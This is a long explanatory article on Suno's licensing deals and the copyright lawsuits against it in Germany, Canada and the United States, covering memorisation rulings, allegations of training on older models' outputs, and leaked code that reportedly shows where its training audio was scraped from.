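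Those claims could have been significant, because Suno itself says BMG co-owns the composition "Johnny B. Goode". That would give BMG a better claim than Universal over outputs that repeat the melody.

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September. Axios reports that Suno trained them on licensed Warner music and user data, and was still adding music from BMG and Believe at launch. Suno told Music Business Worldwide the same day that it had begun adding BMG's music. For BMG's catalogue to affect what users hear, Suno would have to train the models further or release a new version.

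### Believe and TuneCore

Believe distributes music for independent artists and labels, and its subsidiary TuneCore does the same for musicians who release their own work. In April 2026 Believe blocked distribution of tracks made with Suno's models. It reversed the block on 8 September, when it announced a partnership with Suno, citing Suno's progress over the preceding months.

Under the deal, Suno's new models will include music from "participating" Believe and TuneCore artists and labels, who can also opt in to new products the companies develop together. Believe said that "artists who consent to participate will be compensated for their music", according to Music Week. This is the clearest public promise of consent in the three deals, but Believe has not explained how consent works for training. Artists may have to opt in, or they may only be able to opt out. The reference to labels suggests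 that a label may be able to agree on behalf of its artists.

Many musicians who use TuneCore write their own songs and own their recordings, so one person may be able to license both the composition and the recording. A musician who releases a cover version cannot license the composition, because it belongs to somebody else. The companies have not said how they will handle covers, or whether Believe gave up any claims over Suno's past training.

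Under the Believe deal, songs that artists make with Suno's new models can now also qualify for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, which deliver music to the major streaming services. Suno's other partners did not announce a similar arrangement.

### How Suno shares the money

Since launch day, Suno has shared part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it among artists and songwriters. Brody declined to tell Axios the financial terms. Kyncl wrote in a note to staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. At Suno's February revenue rate of about $300 million a year, each percentage point of revenue shared would be worth around $3 million a year.

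Dividing that money fairly is harder than dividing streaming royalties. A streaming service logs which recording a listener played, but Suno has no equivalent log for a generated song, because the model's parameters reflect all of the music in its training data. The partners will need some other measure, such as how many tracks each artist supplied or how popular those tracks are elsewhere. None of them has announced a formula, so musicians cannot tell from the public terms how much to expect.

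Brody says the partnerships are about building new products with artists, not acquiring training data. This description would help Suno in court, because Universal and Sony cite the three deals in their September complaint as proof of a market for AI music licences. If Suno is paying mainly for future products, the deals are weaker evidence of what training rights are worth. But Suno also says that its partners licensed data for training v6, so the deals did include training rights.

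### Retired models and download limits

Suno said on 10 August 2026 that it would retire all of its earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. It had agreed to this in the Warner settlement. Brody said Suno would retire the older models on 9 September, the day v6 arrived. Retiring the disputed models stops people from making new songs with them, but it does not undo the copying over which Universal and Sony are suing.

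The Warner deal also restricted downloads. People on the free plan can play and share a song on Suno but cannot download it. Subscribers pay $8 or $24 a month for a limited number of downloads and can buy more. Record companies care about downloads because a user normally needs the file to put a song on Spotify or another streaming service. The monthly limit makes uploading songs in bulk more expensive, but it does little to stop someone willing to pay.

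Suno has also committed to watermarking and fingerprinting. A watermark is a signal in the audio that software can detect but listeners can't hear, so a streaming service could use it to recognise a track as Suno's. Editing can weaken some watermarks. Fingerprinting, which the labels' experts used on Suno's training data, can catch users who upload somebody else's recording. Neither technique can show which recordings influenced a generated song, so they don't settle how to divide the money.

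Suno says paying subscribers own the songs they generate. Its terms of service transfer whatever rights Suno has in a song to the subscriber, but Suno does not promise that any copyright exists. US copyright law protects only human authorship, and a short prompt may not be enough to qualify. Under the terms, "applicable rights holders" may also be entitled to collect revenue when users distribute songs on other platforms. Suno has not said who those rights holders are or how much they could take.

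### Products built around individual artists

Suno calls the v6 launch the first of two phases. In the second, artists will be able to opt in to products that let fans make music from their work, and those who do will be paid. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already testing this by letting fans change the lyrics and production style of his songs on Suno. Gatie told Axios that it would be a great benefit for artists "if there is a way to monetize it", which suggests the experiment was not yet earning money.

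Licensing such products is more complicated than licensing ordinary Suno songs, because a remix of Gatie's track may use his recording, the composition and his voice at once. Brody said ownership would also work differently because the results would not be original creations. Suno had no payment structure for artists when it launched v6, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Its partners were already receiving revenue by then, but artists still had to wait for their share of revenue from the remix product, which did not exist yet.

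### What Suno says it trained v6 on

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that v6 was "trained entirely from scratch, from the ground up" and used no data from Universal or Sony. He said the training data combined licensed music with user data, and that the team also applied lessons from earlier models. Asked how v6 could be better without the two biggest record companies' catalogues, he credited research, engineering and tuning to users' preferences.

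In machine learning, training a model "from scratch" normally means starting with random parameters rather than continuing to train an existing model. The term doesn't cover the source of the training data, so a developer can train a model from scratch entirely on songs that an older model generated.

Suno's descriptions of the user data have varied. It told Music Business Worldwide that it meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. Suno makes two versions of each song and records signs of which one the user prefers. But *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that, after Universal and Sony sued in September, Suno said in a press statement that the data included contributions from its community as well as preference signals. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) calls the same category users'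 "creations". These accounts are in German and French, so the wording may have shifted in translation. Still, "creations" could include songs that people had generated with the older models.

Suno's terms of service allow it to train on the material users submit and the songs they generate. The terms show that Suno has its users' permission, but not that it trained v6 on all of this material. A user who uploads a record company's music also can't give Suno permission on the company's behalf.

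Even the preference data has some connection to the older models. Software generally has to analyse both songs to learn from a user's choice between them, and before September, nearly all of those songs came from models that Suno had trained on unlicensed recordings.

Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained, and Brody declined to explain how the models work, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*.

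### The labels' claim that v6 learned from older models

Universal and Sony allege that Suno used their recordings in v6 indirectly, through knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. They make this claim in the lawsuit they filed on 18 September, nine days after v6 launched.

A developer can do this by having the old model generate many songs and training the new one on them. Suppose an older Suno model learned a style of bass line from Universal's Motown recordings. It could then generate thousands of songs with similar bass lines. If Suno trained v6 on those songs, v6 could learn the style without being trained on any Motown recordings.

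The labels say this disguises the infringement rather than removing it, because the value of their recordings passes into the old models, then into the songs those models generate and finally into v6. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They rely partly on Suno's own statements about its product. According to Schwarzkopp, chief executive Mikey Shulman said on a *Billboard* podcast that v6 built on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions.

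Suno called the lawsuit fundamentally wrong on the facts and the law. It said it had trained v6 on licensed content, its users' interactions and its team's knowledge. Schwarzkopp interprets this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on older models' outputs, and concludes that the company disputes only whether this was illegal. His reading goes further than the statement he quotes, which does not mention outputs or distillation. In its formal answer on 20 October, Suno made admissions about how it trained its models but otherwise denied the labels' allegations, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

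The allegation is technically plausible, since developers often train new models on older ones' outputs, but it is harder to turn into a copyright claim. The labels' metaphor comes from criminal procedure, where courts often exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no general rule that anything made with the help of an infringing copy is itself infringing. Section 114(b) is another obstacle, because if the older models' songs only imitate Universal's recordings, Suno can argue that training on those songs does not copy the recordings.

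The labels would have a stronger case if some of the songs reproduced actual sounds from their recordings. If the court decides that the original training was infringement, the labels may seek the profits from it, and could argue that these include some of what v6 earns. They might also ask for an order that covers v6 as well as the models Suno has already retired. If the court decides that the original training was fair use, the claim about v6 seems unlikely to succeed.

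Evidence about v6 may take a long time to emerge. The labels' experts inspected the training data for Suno's older models in the 2024 case, before v6 existed. The September lawsuit is the obvious place to examine v6's training data, but Suno has asked the court to pause it.

### Udio's closed platform

Udio, the rival that the labels sued at the same time as Suno, has agreed to different terms. Since October 2025, when it settled with Universal, it has signed licences with Universal, Warner, the independent labels' licensing agency Merlin and the music publisher Kobalt. Its platform is what the industry calls a "walled garden", where users cannot download their songs or distribute them elsewhere.

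Universal has championed this model, which clearly serves its commercial interests because songs that never leave Udio cannot take a share of the royalties on Spotify. A closed platform can also count every play, and it can remove a song if an artist withdraws consent, which is not reliably possible once people have downloaded the file.

Universal accepts some AI music products on large streaming services. In May 2026 it became the first company to license a tool that Spotify is developing to let fans make covers and remixes. Spotify plans to sell the tool as an extra for Premium subscribers.

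Suno has rejected the closed model. In February 2026 its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". An important reason is that some musicians finish their songs outside Suno. Gatie, for example, uses it to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers, which would be awkward if he could not download the audio. Downloads are also one of the main things Suno's subscribers pay for, and its agreement with Believe depends on artists being able to release their songs.

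Warner has licensed both companies, so it evidently doesn't consider a closed platform essential. When Warner announced the Suno deal, Kyncl said AI companies should reflect the value of music "on and off platform". Warner appears willing to let songs leave Suno if downloads are limited and rights holders get paid. Universal may consider those limits too weak, especially since subscribers can buy more downloads.

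Udio's closed platform, which keeps users' songs on the service, has not satisfied every label either. Sony has not settled with Udio and sued it again on 20 July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*. Sony says Udio copied these recordings to train its models, a complaint that a closed platform does not address.

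### The musicians' union sues Warner and Universal

The deals also led the American Federation of Musicians, whose members play on the labels' recordings, to sue Warner and Universal in June 2026. The union alleges that the labels licensed its members' work for AI training without the musicians' consent and did not share the settlement money with them, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno, so only the claims against Warner involve money from Suno.

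The union represents many session musicians, who usually receive a fee for the session, do not own the recording and do not earn royalties from the label as the featured artist does. Much of their right to further payment comes from agreements between the union and the record companies. Warner's public promises about AI revenue refer to "artists and songwriters", so it is unclear whether session musicians would get anything.

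The case may therefore depend more on contracts than on copyright. The labels could argue that they own the recordings and are free to license them, and that a settlement compensates them for their own losses. The union could argue that AI training is a new use of its members' performances and requires a new payment. If the musicians are entitled to a share of licence income but not of damages, it could also matter how the labels divided the money between past infringement and future licences.

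A victory for the union might not cost Suno anything, because the musicians want a share of what the labels received. But if a court found that Warner needed the musicians' consent to license their performances for training, the ruling could raise doubts about some of the recordings Warner supplied for v6.

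## Collecting societies and Round Hill sue over compositions

The Munich Regional Court decided most of a case about six compositions against Suno on 31 July 2026. GEMA, the German collecting society that brought the case, licenses music for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. It sued on 21 January 2025 after Suno failed to answer repeated requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The court heard the case on 9 March 2026.

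The songs are "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit by Kristina Bach; "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", which Boney M. recorded; Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young"; and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued only over the music, not the lyrics or any recording.

### How GEMA tested Suno

GEMA's staff and lawyers used much the same method as the record labels had in 2024. They pasted a song's lyrics into Suno, added the title and a general style, and ran the same prompt repeatedly. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, according to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026). GEMA submitted one output for each song, all from versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model.

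| Song | Style entered | Times GEMA ran the prompt | What the judges heard in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | Nearly identical chorus melody, same key and tempo |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | Nearly identical verse melody |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | Slightly altered vocal lines and a simpler bass riff |
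| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | Verse melody with one small difference, over a doubled beat |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | Same rhythm, with a chorus like a lower harmony part |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | Latino pop | 4 | Largely the same melody, slightly flat in places |

The number of attempts matters because GEMA chose which outputs to submit. Suno makes two tracks for each prompt, so GEMA may have had as many as 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from. GEMA said that other outputs also infringed, but it did not submit them to the court. The tests therefore show that Suno could reproduce the songs, but not how often it did.

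Both sides hired music experts, and the judges played every original and every output at the hearing. The judges first had to decide whether each composition was original enough for copyright. Suno said none was, though its own expert found some originality in parts of most of them. Part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a traditional Turkish song, "Kâtibim", but the judges found that the songwriters had created something new by joining that material to a chorus of their own, and that Suno's output repeated the combination.

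The judges compared the tracks by asking whether an average listener would recognise the creative parts of the original, not whether the two sounded alike overall. GEMA exaggerates when it calls the outputs "indistinguishable" from the originals, because the judges noted many changes, including simpler chords and a missing introduction and trumpet solo. They decided that the song was still recognisable despite these changes.

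### Why a new performance can copy a song

GEMA did not need to find any audio from Boney M.'s or Alphaville's recordings in Suno's outputs, because anyone who performs a song's melody or lyrics uses the composition, whatever the voice or instruments. A band that records a cover therefore owes money to the song's writers or publishers. US law lets anyone record a cover of a released song without permission, but only if they follow the statutory procedure and pay a royalty. The label that owns the original recording gets nothing, because section 114(b) allows others to imitate its sounds.

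A Suno output that uses an existing song's melody is much like an unlicensed cover, so the owner of the composition can cite the output itself as an infringing copy.

The same kind of test was therefore more useful to GEMA than to Universal and Sony, because GEMA represented the writers of the tunes it tested. When the labels got Suno to produce something like the chorus of "Johnny B. Goode", Suno could reply that other companies owned the tune.

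Leaving out the lyrics also helped GEMA. Its staff had typed the lyrics, but not the melodies, into the prompts, so Suno could have blamed GEMA for the lyrics appearing in the output.

Most Suno tracks probably do not repeat anyone's melody or lyrics, so composition owners have no claim over them. Owners can still object to the copies Suno made for training.

### Copies inside the model

GEMA also argued that the model itself contained copies of the six songs. Suno denied this, saying that a model holds statistical patterns, that its parameters had too little room to store even 1% of the training data, and that no existing device could play the parameters as music.

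The judges concluded that the melodies in the outputs must have come from the model. Suno accepted that it had trained on all six songs, and the judges found the outputs too long and too close to the originals for coincidence. The remaining possibility was that the lyrics in the prompts had produced the melodies. Suno argued that syllables and stresses shape a tune. The judges agreed that they can influence the rhythm, but pointed out that a singer can set the same words to a completely different melody, at another speed and in another key.

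They also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense words that imitated the sounds and rhymes of well-known lyrics. Suno produced music that closely resembled the original songs, which is hard to explain unless the model had learned to connect particular sounds with particular tunes.

Suno described the process to the court in much the same way. It said that its training data could contain several versions of a song, and that the model would then learn strong links between the music and details such as the title or lyrics. A user who entered those details would tend to get similar music. Researchers call it memorisation when a model retains enough of a training example to reproduce at least part of it.

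The judges ruled that a song memorised by a model is legally a copy. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner and in any form", and the judges saw no reason to treat parameters differently from an MP3, which discards some of the sound, or from certain JPEG images, whose data is scattered through the file. It was enough that people could hear the song again with the help of a machine. GEMA did not have to identify the parameters that held "Daddy Cool", or show that Suno's model had memorised anything beyond the six songs.

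The comparison with an MP3 is imperfect because an MP3 plays the same song every time, while Suno's output varies, and GEMA ran one prompt 176 times. The judges answered that the core of the model always calculates the same probabilities from the same input, and that Suno's software adds randomness afterwards when it chooses among them. So, in their view, a song can be in the model even if the random choice often doesn't produce it. This explanation is sound but limited. The judges refused Suno's request for an independent expert on the point, and a higher court could disagree with that refusal.

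The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the German ruling contradicts an English decision in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability's image generator was not an infringing copy because the model did not store the pictures it had learned from.

### Suno's defences in Munich

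Suno relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. The exception lets people copy works for such analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The judges accepted that it can cover the copies a developer makes to prepare training data, but held that it does not cover songs that remain in the finished model, because those copies are no longer there for analysis.

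The judges also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs. Suno said it took them from YouTube between early 2023 and the first half of 2024, and the judges held that it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to do so. They therefore did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out through a notice on its website. German law protects both copy controls and access controls, so this finding does not settle the American dispute over which kind the cipher is.

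Suno also argued that GEMA, as the user, had made the infringing outputs. Suno's terms of service forbid users to enter other people's lyrics, and the company told the court that it had filters to catch them. GEMA replied that these filters did not exist when it sued. The judges held Suno responsible because it had chosen the training data, trained the model and offered the service, while GEMA's prompts did not determine the music. They cited YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno as a sign that the company could have expected this use.

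That reasoning depends on the prompts being simple. The judges distinguished simple prompts from a series of instructions that steers the model towards a particular song, and left open whether a user who gives such instructions could be responsible instead.

The judges rejected one of GEMA's arguments, that Suno had infringed the right to make the songs available on demand. That right applies when people can get a work at a time of their choosing, and a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song cannot do that. But the judges found that Suno had infringed a more general right to communicate works to the public, so losing the argument made little practical difference to GEMA.

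### A German ruling on training in America

The most unusual part of the case concerns training that took place in the United States. A German law lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in a single court, even if the infringements happened in different places. The Munich judges held that this includes places outside Germany. The rule applies only to collecting societies, so a record label or an individual songwriter could not use it to bring a similar case in Munich.

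The judges then had to apply American copyright law. Suno argued that its training was fair use and cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two California rulings that favoured AI developers. But the court held that fair use does not protect the training of a music generator whose outputs reproduce the works it trained on, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets €250,000 penalty per breach* (2026).

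GEMA describes the German ruling more broadly, as confirmation that American law requires AI companies to obtain licences from GEMA. The ruling covers six songs that Suno's model had memorised, and a court could reach a different result for a song that the model cannot reproduce. American judges do not have to follow the ruling. Judge Saylor, who will rule on fair use in the labels' case in Massachusetts, is also considering different facts, because the labels have not claimed that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings. The ruling is likely to be more useful to composition owners, who can claim that Suno's outputs infringe their compositions.

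### What the court ordered

Suno must stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany, offering those models there and distributing the outputs that GEMA submitted. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. For four of the songs, Suno must also give GEMA an account of its use in Germany since 1 July 2023, including revenue, and pay damages. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reported that the court has not set the amount. The award covers what Suno did in Germany, not the training in the United States.

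The award doesn't cover the two Alphaville songs because GEMA asked only for an injunction over them. One of their three writers had not signed an agreement giving GEMA the right to license the songs for AI. GEMA collected such agreements for all six songs between September 2024 and October 2025, mostly after it had sued, and Suno challenged them in detail. For "Daddy Cool", the court heard a witness on who had composed the music and whether the late composer's representatives could sign for him. Ownership may be just as contentious in the American cases, which involve hundreds or thousands of songs.

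The order may have a limited effect on Suno's current service because it refers to versions 3.5 and 4, which Suno has retired. But German injunctions normally also cover conduct that is the same in substance, so a newer model that had memorised "Forever Young" could still breach it. Suno told the court in April 2026 that it no longer kept any model on servers in Germany, but the judges disregarded the statement because it came too late. The ban on training in the United States may be particularly hard to enforce, since German authorities have no power to act there.

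The judgment is not final, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). By early September, Suno had said it might appeal. GEMA can enforce the injunctions in the meantime if it deposits €150,000 as security for each of the four prohibitions. A higher court in Munich is considering OpenAI's appeal against a ruling GEMA won in November 2025 over song lyrics that ChatGPT's underlying models had memorised. That appeal could test the reasoning about copies inside a model before any court reviews the Suno judgment.

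### Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada

The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen City Court in November 2025. The case was still pending in September 2026 and, like GEMA's, concerns the copying of songs to train the model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Canada’s SOCAN sues Suno*. It could lead to a second European ruling on such copying. Danish judges do not have to follow the Munich court, but both countries' laws implement the same EU copyright directives. Either country's courts could ask the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the directives, and its answer would apply throughout the EU.

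Canada's SOCAN took a different approach when it sued Suno in the Federal Court of Canada on 2 September 2026, alleging that Suno infringes the performing rights in its members' songs by generating and streaming copies of them (Singh, 2026, *SOCAN sues AI music platform Suno over allegedly infringing music outputs*). The performing right covers playing a song to the public, which in Canada includes streaming. SOCAN does not have to prove where Suno trained its models, because its claim concerns what people in Canada can hear.

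SOCAN lists 150 Suno tracks that it says copy 137 songs, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN Sues Suno Over Alleged Copyright Infringement*. The songs include Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now", Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi" and Tom Cochrane's "Life Is a Highway". *Canadian music rights org sues AI music generator Suno for copyright infringement* (Mach, 2026) reports that SOCAN calls some of the tracks "virtually identical" to the originals and alleges that Suno trained on SOCAN members' music.

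The tracks are easy to find through Suno's public "Explore" page, according to SOCAN's *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity*. This may give SOCAN better evidence than GEMA had. If ordinary users made the tracks, Suno cannot argue that a plaintiff generated them through repeated prompting, and their presence on the page shows that Suno produces such tracks outside tests run for a lawsuit.

Suno lets users upload audio as a starting point, however, so the melody of a published track may have come from a user's file rather than from the model. That would weaken any claim about training, but it may matter less to a claim about streaming. Suno could still answer a streaming claim by arguing that it merely hosts what its users publish. The Munich judges rejected a similar argument, but their case concerned the generator, not songs that users had chosen to share.

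### Why American performing-rights organisations have not sued

ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American performing-rights organisations, represent songwriters and publishers much as SOCAN does, but neither has brought a case like these, probably because they hold fewer rights. American law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement, and songwriters and publishers give ASCAP and BMI a non-exclusive right to license public performances. So when a bar plays music without a licence, the copyright owners normally have to be plaintiffs in any lawsuit.

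The performing right also covers only part of the dispute. Downloading a song, training a model on it and generating a file that repeats the song all involve copying. In the United States, publishers usually control the right to copy a composition. GEMA can sue over both copying and performance because its members grant it exclusive rights to both.

Even a dispute over streaming might not lead ASCAP or BMI to sue for infringement. Under antitrust settlements dating from 1941, both must license any service that applies, and a federal judge can set the fee if the two sides disagree. Suno could therefore get permission to stream songs from their catalogues without resolving the dispute over its training copies. In the United States, it makes more sense for the publishers to sue.

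### Round Hill's lawsuit

Round Hill Music, an American company that buys and manages music rights, sued Suno on 17 August 2026 and filed a separate case against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, the same day. The listed songs include the Goo Goo Dolls' "Iris", Bonnie Tyler's "Total Eclipse of the Heart" and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", according to Music Week's *Round Hill Music sues Suno and Anthropic in the US*.

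The lawsuit covers fewer than the 200,000-plus copyrights Round Hill says it manages. The plaintiffs, Round Hill Music LP and five related companies, own or control all or part of 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings, according to the music distributor iMusician. They have so far listed only 500 works, all compositions. Round Hill calls the list a "bellwether", meaning a sample that stands for the rest, and plans to amend it to cover both compositions and recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* (2026).

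Round Hill may avoid the refusal that Universal and Sony met when they tried to expand their first case at a late stage. It has said from the start that its list will grow, so Suno will find it harder to claim it was surprised.

Round Hill accuses Suno of copying its music onto company servers, bypassing technical protections and removing the data that identifies the songs and their owners. It seeks up to $1 billion each from Suno and Anthropic, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to 1bn apiece*. The 500 songs currently listed would bring at most $75 million in infringement damages, at the maximum of $150,000 per song for wilful infringement. Round Hill would have to prove wilful infringement of nearly 6,700 works to reach $1 billion through those damages alone.

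In the Anthropic case, Round Hill treats each model release as a new act of copying. The theory resembles the Munich court's finding that a model can contain copies of songs, and it would be useful against Suno, which often replaces its models. American law may allow it, since the Copyright Act's definition of a copy includes objects from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine or device". In 2024 a federal judge in California let visual artists pursue a similar theory against Stability AI, but he did not decide whether it was correct. Round Hill would still need evidence that a particular model had memorised its songs.

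Round Hill's chief executive, Josh Gruss, said in a statement that CDO Magazine published, "We intend to take these cases to trial". He added that the company would not accept a resolution that deprived songwriters and artists of their rightful share, which seems to leave room for a settlement on better terms. BMG had settled with Suno five days before Round Hill sued. Its licence of 12 August also resolved Suno's earlier use of BMG's music, according to Music Business Worldwide.

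Suno did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Round Hill expects Suno to argue fair use, as it has in the other American cases, and Round Hill has already responded that "there is nothing fair about that use", according to Complete Music Update's *Round Hill joins the AI lawsuit party, targets Suno and Anthropic* (2026).

### The claim against Bright Data

Round Hill is also suing Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells tools for collecting information from websites. Round Hill alleges that Suno used these tools to take millions of tracks from music platforms, and that Bright Data is liable for supplying the means to get past the platforms' protections. Suno has admitted using YT-DLP, but Bright Data's role is so far only an allegation.

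Suing a supplier may get around Suno's argument that YouTube's cipher controls copying and not access. The American ban on selling circumvention tools covers both kinds of protection, so a court could accept Suno's description of the cipher and still find that a supplier broke the law.

The ban applies only to products that are designed mainly for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention, so Round Hill would have to show more than Suno's use of the tools. Bright Data can reply that businesses use its services for many ordinary purposes, such as comparing prices. It defeated an earlier challenge in January 2024, when a federal judge in California rejected Meta's claim that it had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram by collecting public information while logged out. That case concerned a contract and did not involve technical protections on music.

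The claim could help Round Hill even if it fails, because Bright Data may have records of what its customer downloaded and when. Round Hill could use those records to identify the copied songs, whereas Universal and Sony had to rely only on Suno's own files.

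## Eight Mile Style's lawsuit over Eminem songs

Eight Mile Style's lawsuit covers far less music than Round Hill's, nearly all of it written by Eminem and his co-writers. Eight Mile and a second company, Martin Affiliated, sued Suno on 6 November 2026 over 269 compositions, including "Lose Yourself", "Stan" and "The Real Slim Shady". Their case, number 3:26-cv-13399, has three counts: copyright infringement, circumvention, and removal of rights information. According to *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a legal analysis written by ChatGPT, the Presley plaintiffs have the same lawyers and make many of the same technical allegations about how Suno obtained and processed songs.

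### The plaintiffs and their earlier lawsuits

The Bass Brothers, who produced Eminem's early records, co-founded Eight Mile, which controls his early catalogue, according to American Songwriter's *Eminem's Publishing Company Sues Meta for $109 Million Over Copyright Infringement*. Eminem is not a plaintiff against Suno and did not join the Meta case. As a co-writer, he may be due part of anything Eight Mile recovers, depending on private contracts.

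Other people also wrote parts of these songs. Dido, for example, is credited on "Stan" because the song samples her "Thank You". In the United States, one co-owner of a composition can generally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as it shares the money with them. Suno could therefore seek a licence from a co-owner of some of the 269 songs, though a new licence would not normally excuse copies Suno had already made.

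Eight Mile and Martin Affiliated have sued large technology companies before. In August 2019 they sued Spotify in Nashville (Feldberg, 2019, *Eminem's Publisher Sues Spotify For Copyright Infringement*). They said Spotify had streamed about 250 songs billions of times without a licence and had sent only "random payments of some sort", according to Rolling Stone India's *Eminem Publisher Sues Spotify for Copyright Infringement*.

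Judge Aleta Trauger ruled for Spotify in August 2024, although she found that it had no valid licence for the songs. Eight Mile had let Spotify believe that Kobalt, which collected its royalties, could license them. Trauger concluded that Eight Mile had passed up chances to correct the mistake because infringement damages would be worth more than royalties.

That defence is unlikely to work for Suno, which has not publicly claimed that anyone led it to believe it had a licence from Eight Mile. The ruling could still affect the size of an award. Judges and juries have wide discretion over statutory damages, and Suno may argue that a publisher with this history deserves a sum near the bottom of the range.

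The case against Meta is still open. Eight Mile sued in Michigan on 30 May 2025 over 243 songs in the music libraries of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta said it had been negotiating in good faith when Eight Mile "chose to sue", according to 92.9 NIN, a radio station. Eight Mile's $109 million claim matches the maximum award of $150,000 per song, multiplied by three for the three services. That calculation may be hard to defend, because the usual limit is one award per work.

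In September 2025 Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It called Eight Mile "notoriously litigious" and objected that the publisher had identified infringements of only two of the 243 songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves to Toss 'Litigious' Eminem Publisher's Copyright Case* (2025). On 16 June 2026 Judge Brandy McMillion let the main claim proceed. She held that it was enough at this stage for Eight Mile to allege that Meta had reproduced the songs and stored them in its libraries without permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eminem Publisher Advances Core Copyright Claims Against Meta* (2026). But she found that Eight Mile had not adequately supported its claims that Meta was responsible for infringement by others.

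Both parts of the ruling are relevant to the Suno case, although a California judge does not have to follow a Michigan one. Eight Mile has published examples of Suno outputs for only some of its songs, but McMillion's decision suggests that a plaintiff can sue over a long list of songs without first proving each copy. The copyright count against Suno appears to allege only direct infringement, meaning that Suno itself did the copying. This avoids the claims that failed against Meta but makes it more important to establish who is responsible for a song that a user requests.

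### The leaked code

Press reports of Eight Mile's complaint name YouTube, Deezer and Genius as Suno's sources. The same three platforms appear in the headline of 404 Media's July 2026 article *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, which was based on source code that a hacker had taken from Suno. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs in both November cases draw on alleged leaked code, tests of Suno's outputs and the company's own statements.

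The hacker got in by infecting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals developers' login details. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in it record how much audio Suno had collected in each of several datasets:

| Dataset name in the code | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
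| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

These add up to 381,813 hours, or about 44 years of continuous listening. "ytm" probably stands for YouTube Music, in which case YouTube supplied about 70% of the total. Pond5 is a stock music library, and IMSLP is an online collection of mostly classical scores and recordings.

According to another file, Suno had collected 2,013,545 "music clips" from YouTube Music. Dividing the 113,879 hours by that number gives an average of 3 minutes 24 seconds, about the length of a pop song. Suno may have updated the two files at different times, but the average suggests it saved whole tracks rather than short excerpts. At that length, all the datasets together would contain nearly 7 million tracks. Suno has admitted training on tens of millions of recordings, so the leaked figures probably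 describe only part of what it collected.

The code is probably genuine, because Suno confirmed a breach, which it said "primarily involved outdated source code that is no longer in use". The code's age does not help Suno much, because the plaintiffs are suing over copies Suno made when the code was new.

Jamendo, a music licensing platform in Luxembourg, sued Suno on 29 June 2026, about two weeks before the leak became public. It alleges that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks that was available only for non-commercial academic use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. Spread over that many tracks, the 3,726 hours in the leaked code would average four minutes each, a typical song length, so Jamendo's figure provides a little independent support for the leak.

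The code also shows that Suno used proxies from Bright Data, the company that Round Hill is suing, to collect songs from YouTube. A proxy passes on a request from a different internet address, so thousands of downloads by one company can look like visits from many people. Eight Mile has sued only Suno, but another music company, Gerencia 360 Music, sued both Suno and Bright Data in the Northern District of California on 31 August 2026 (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026).

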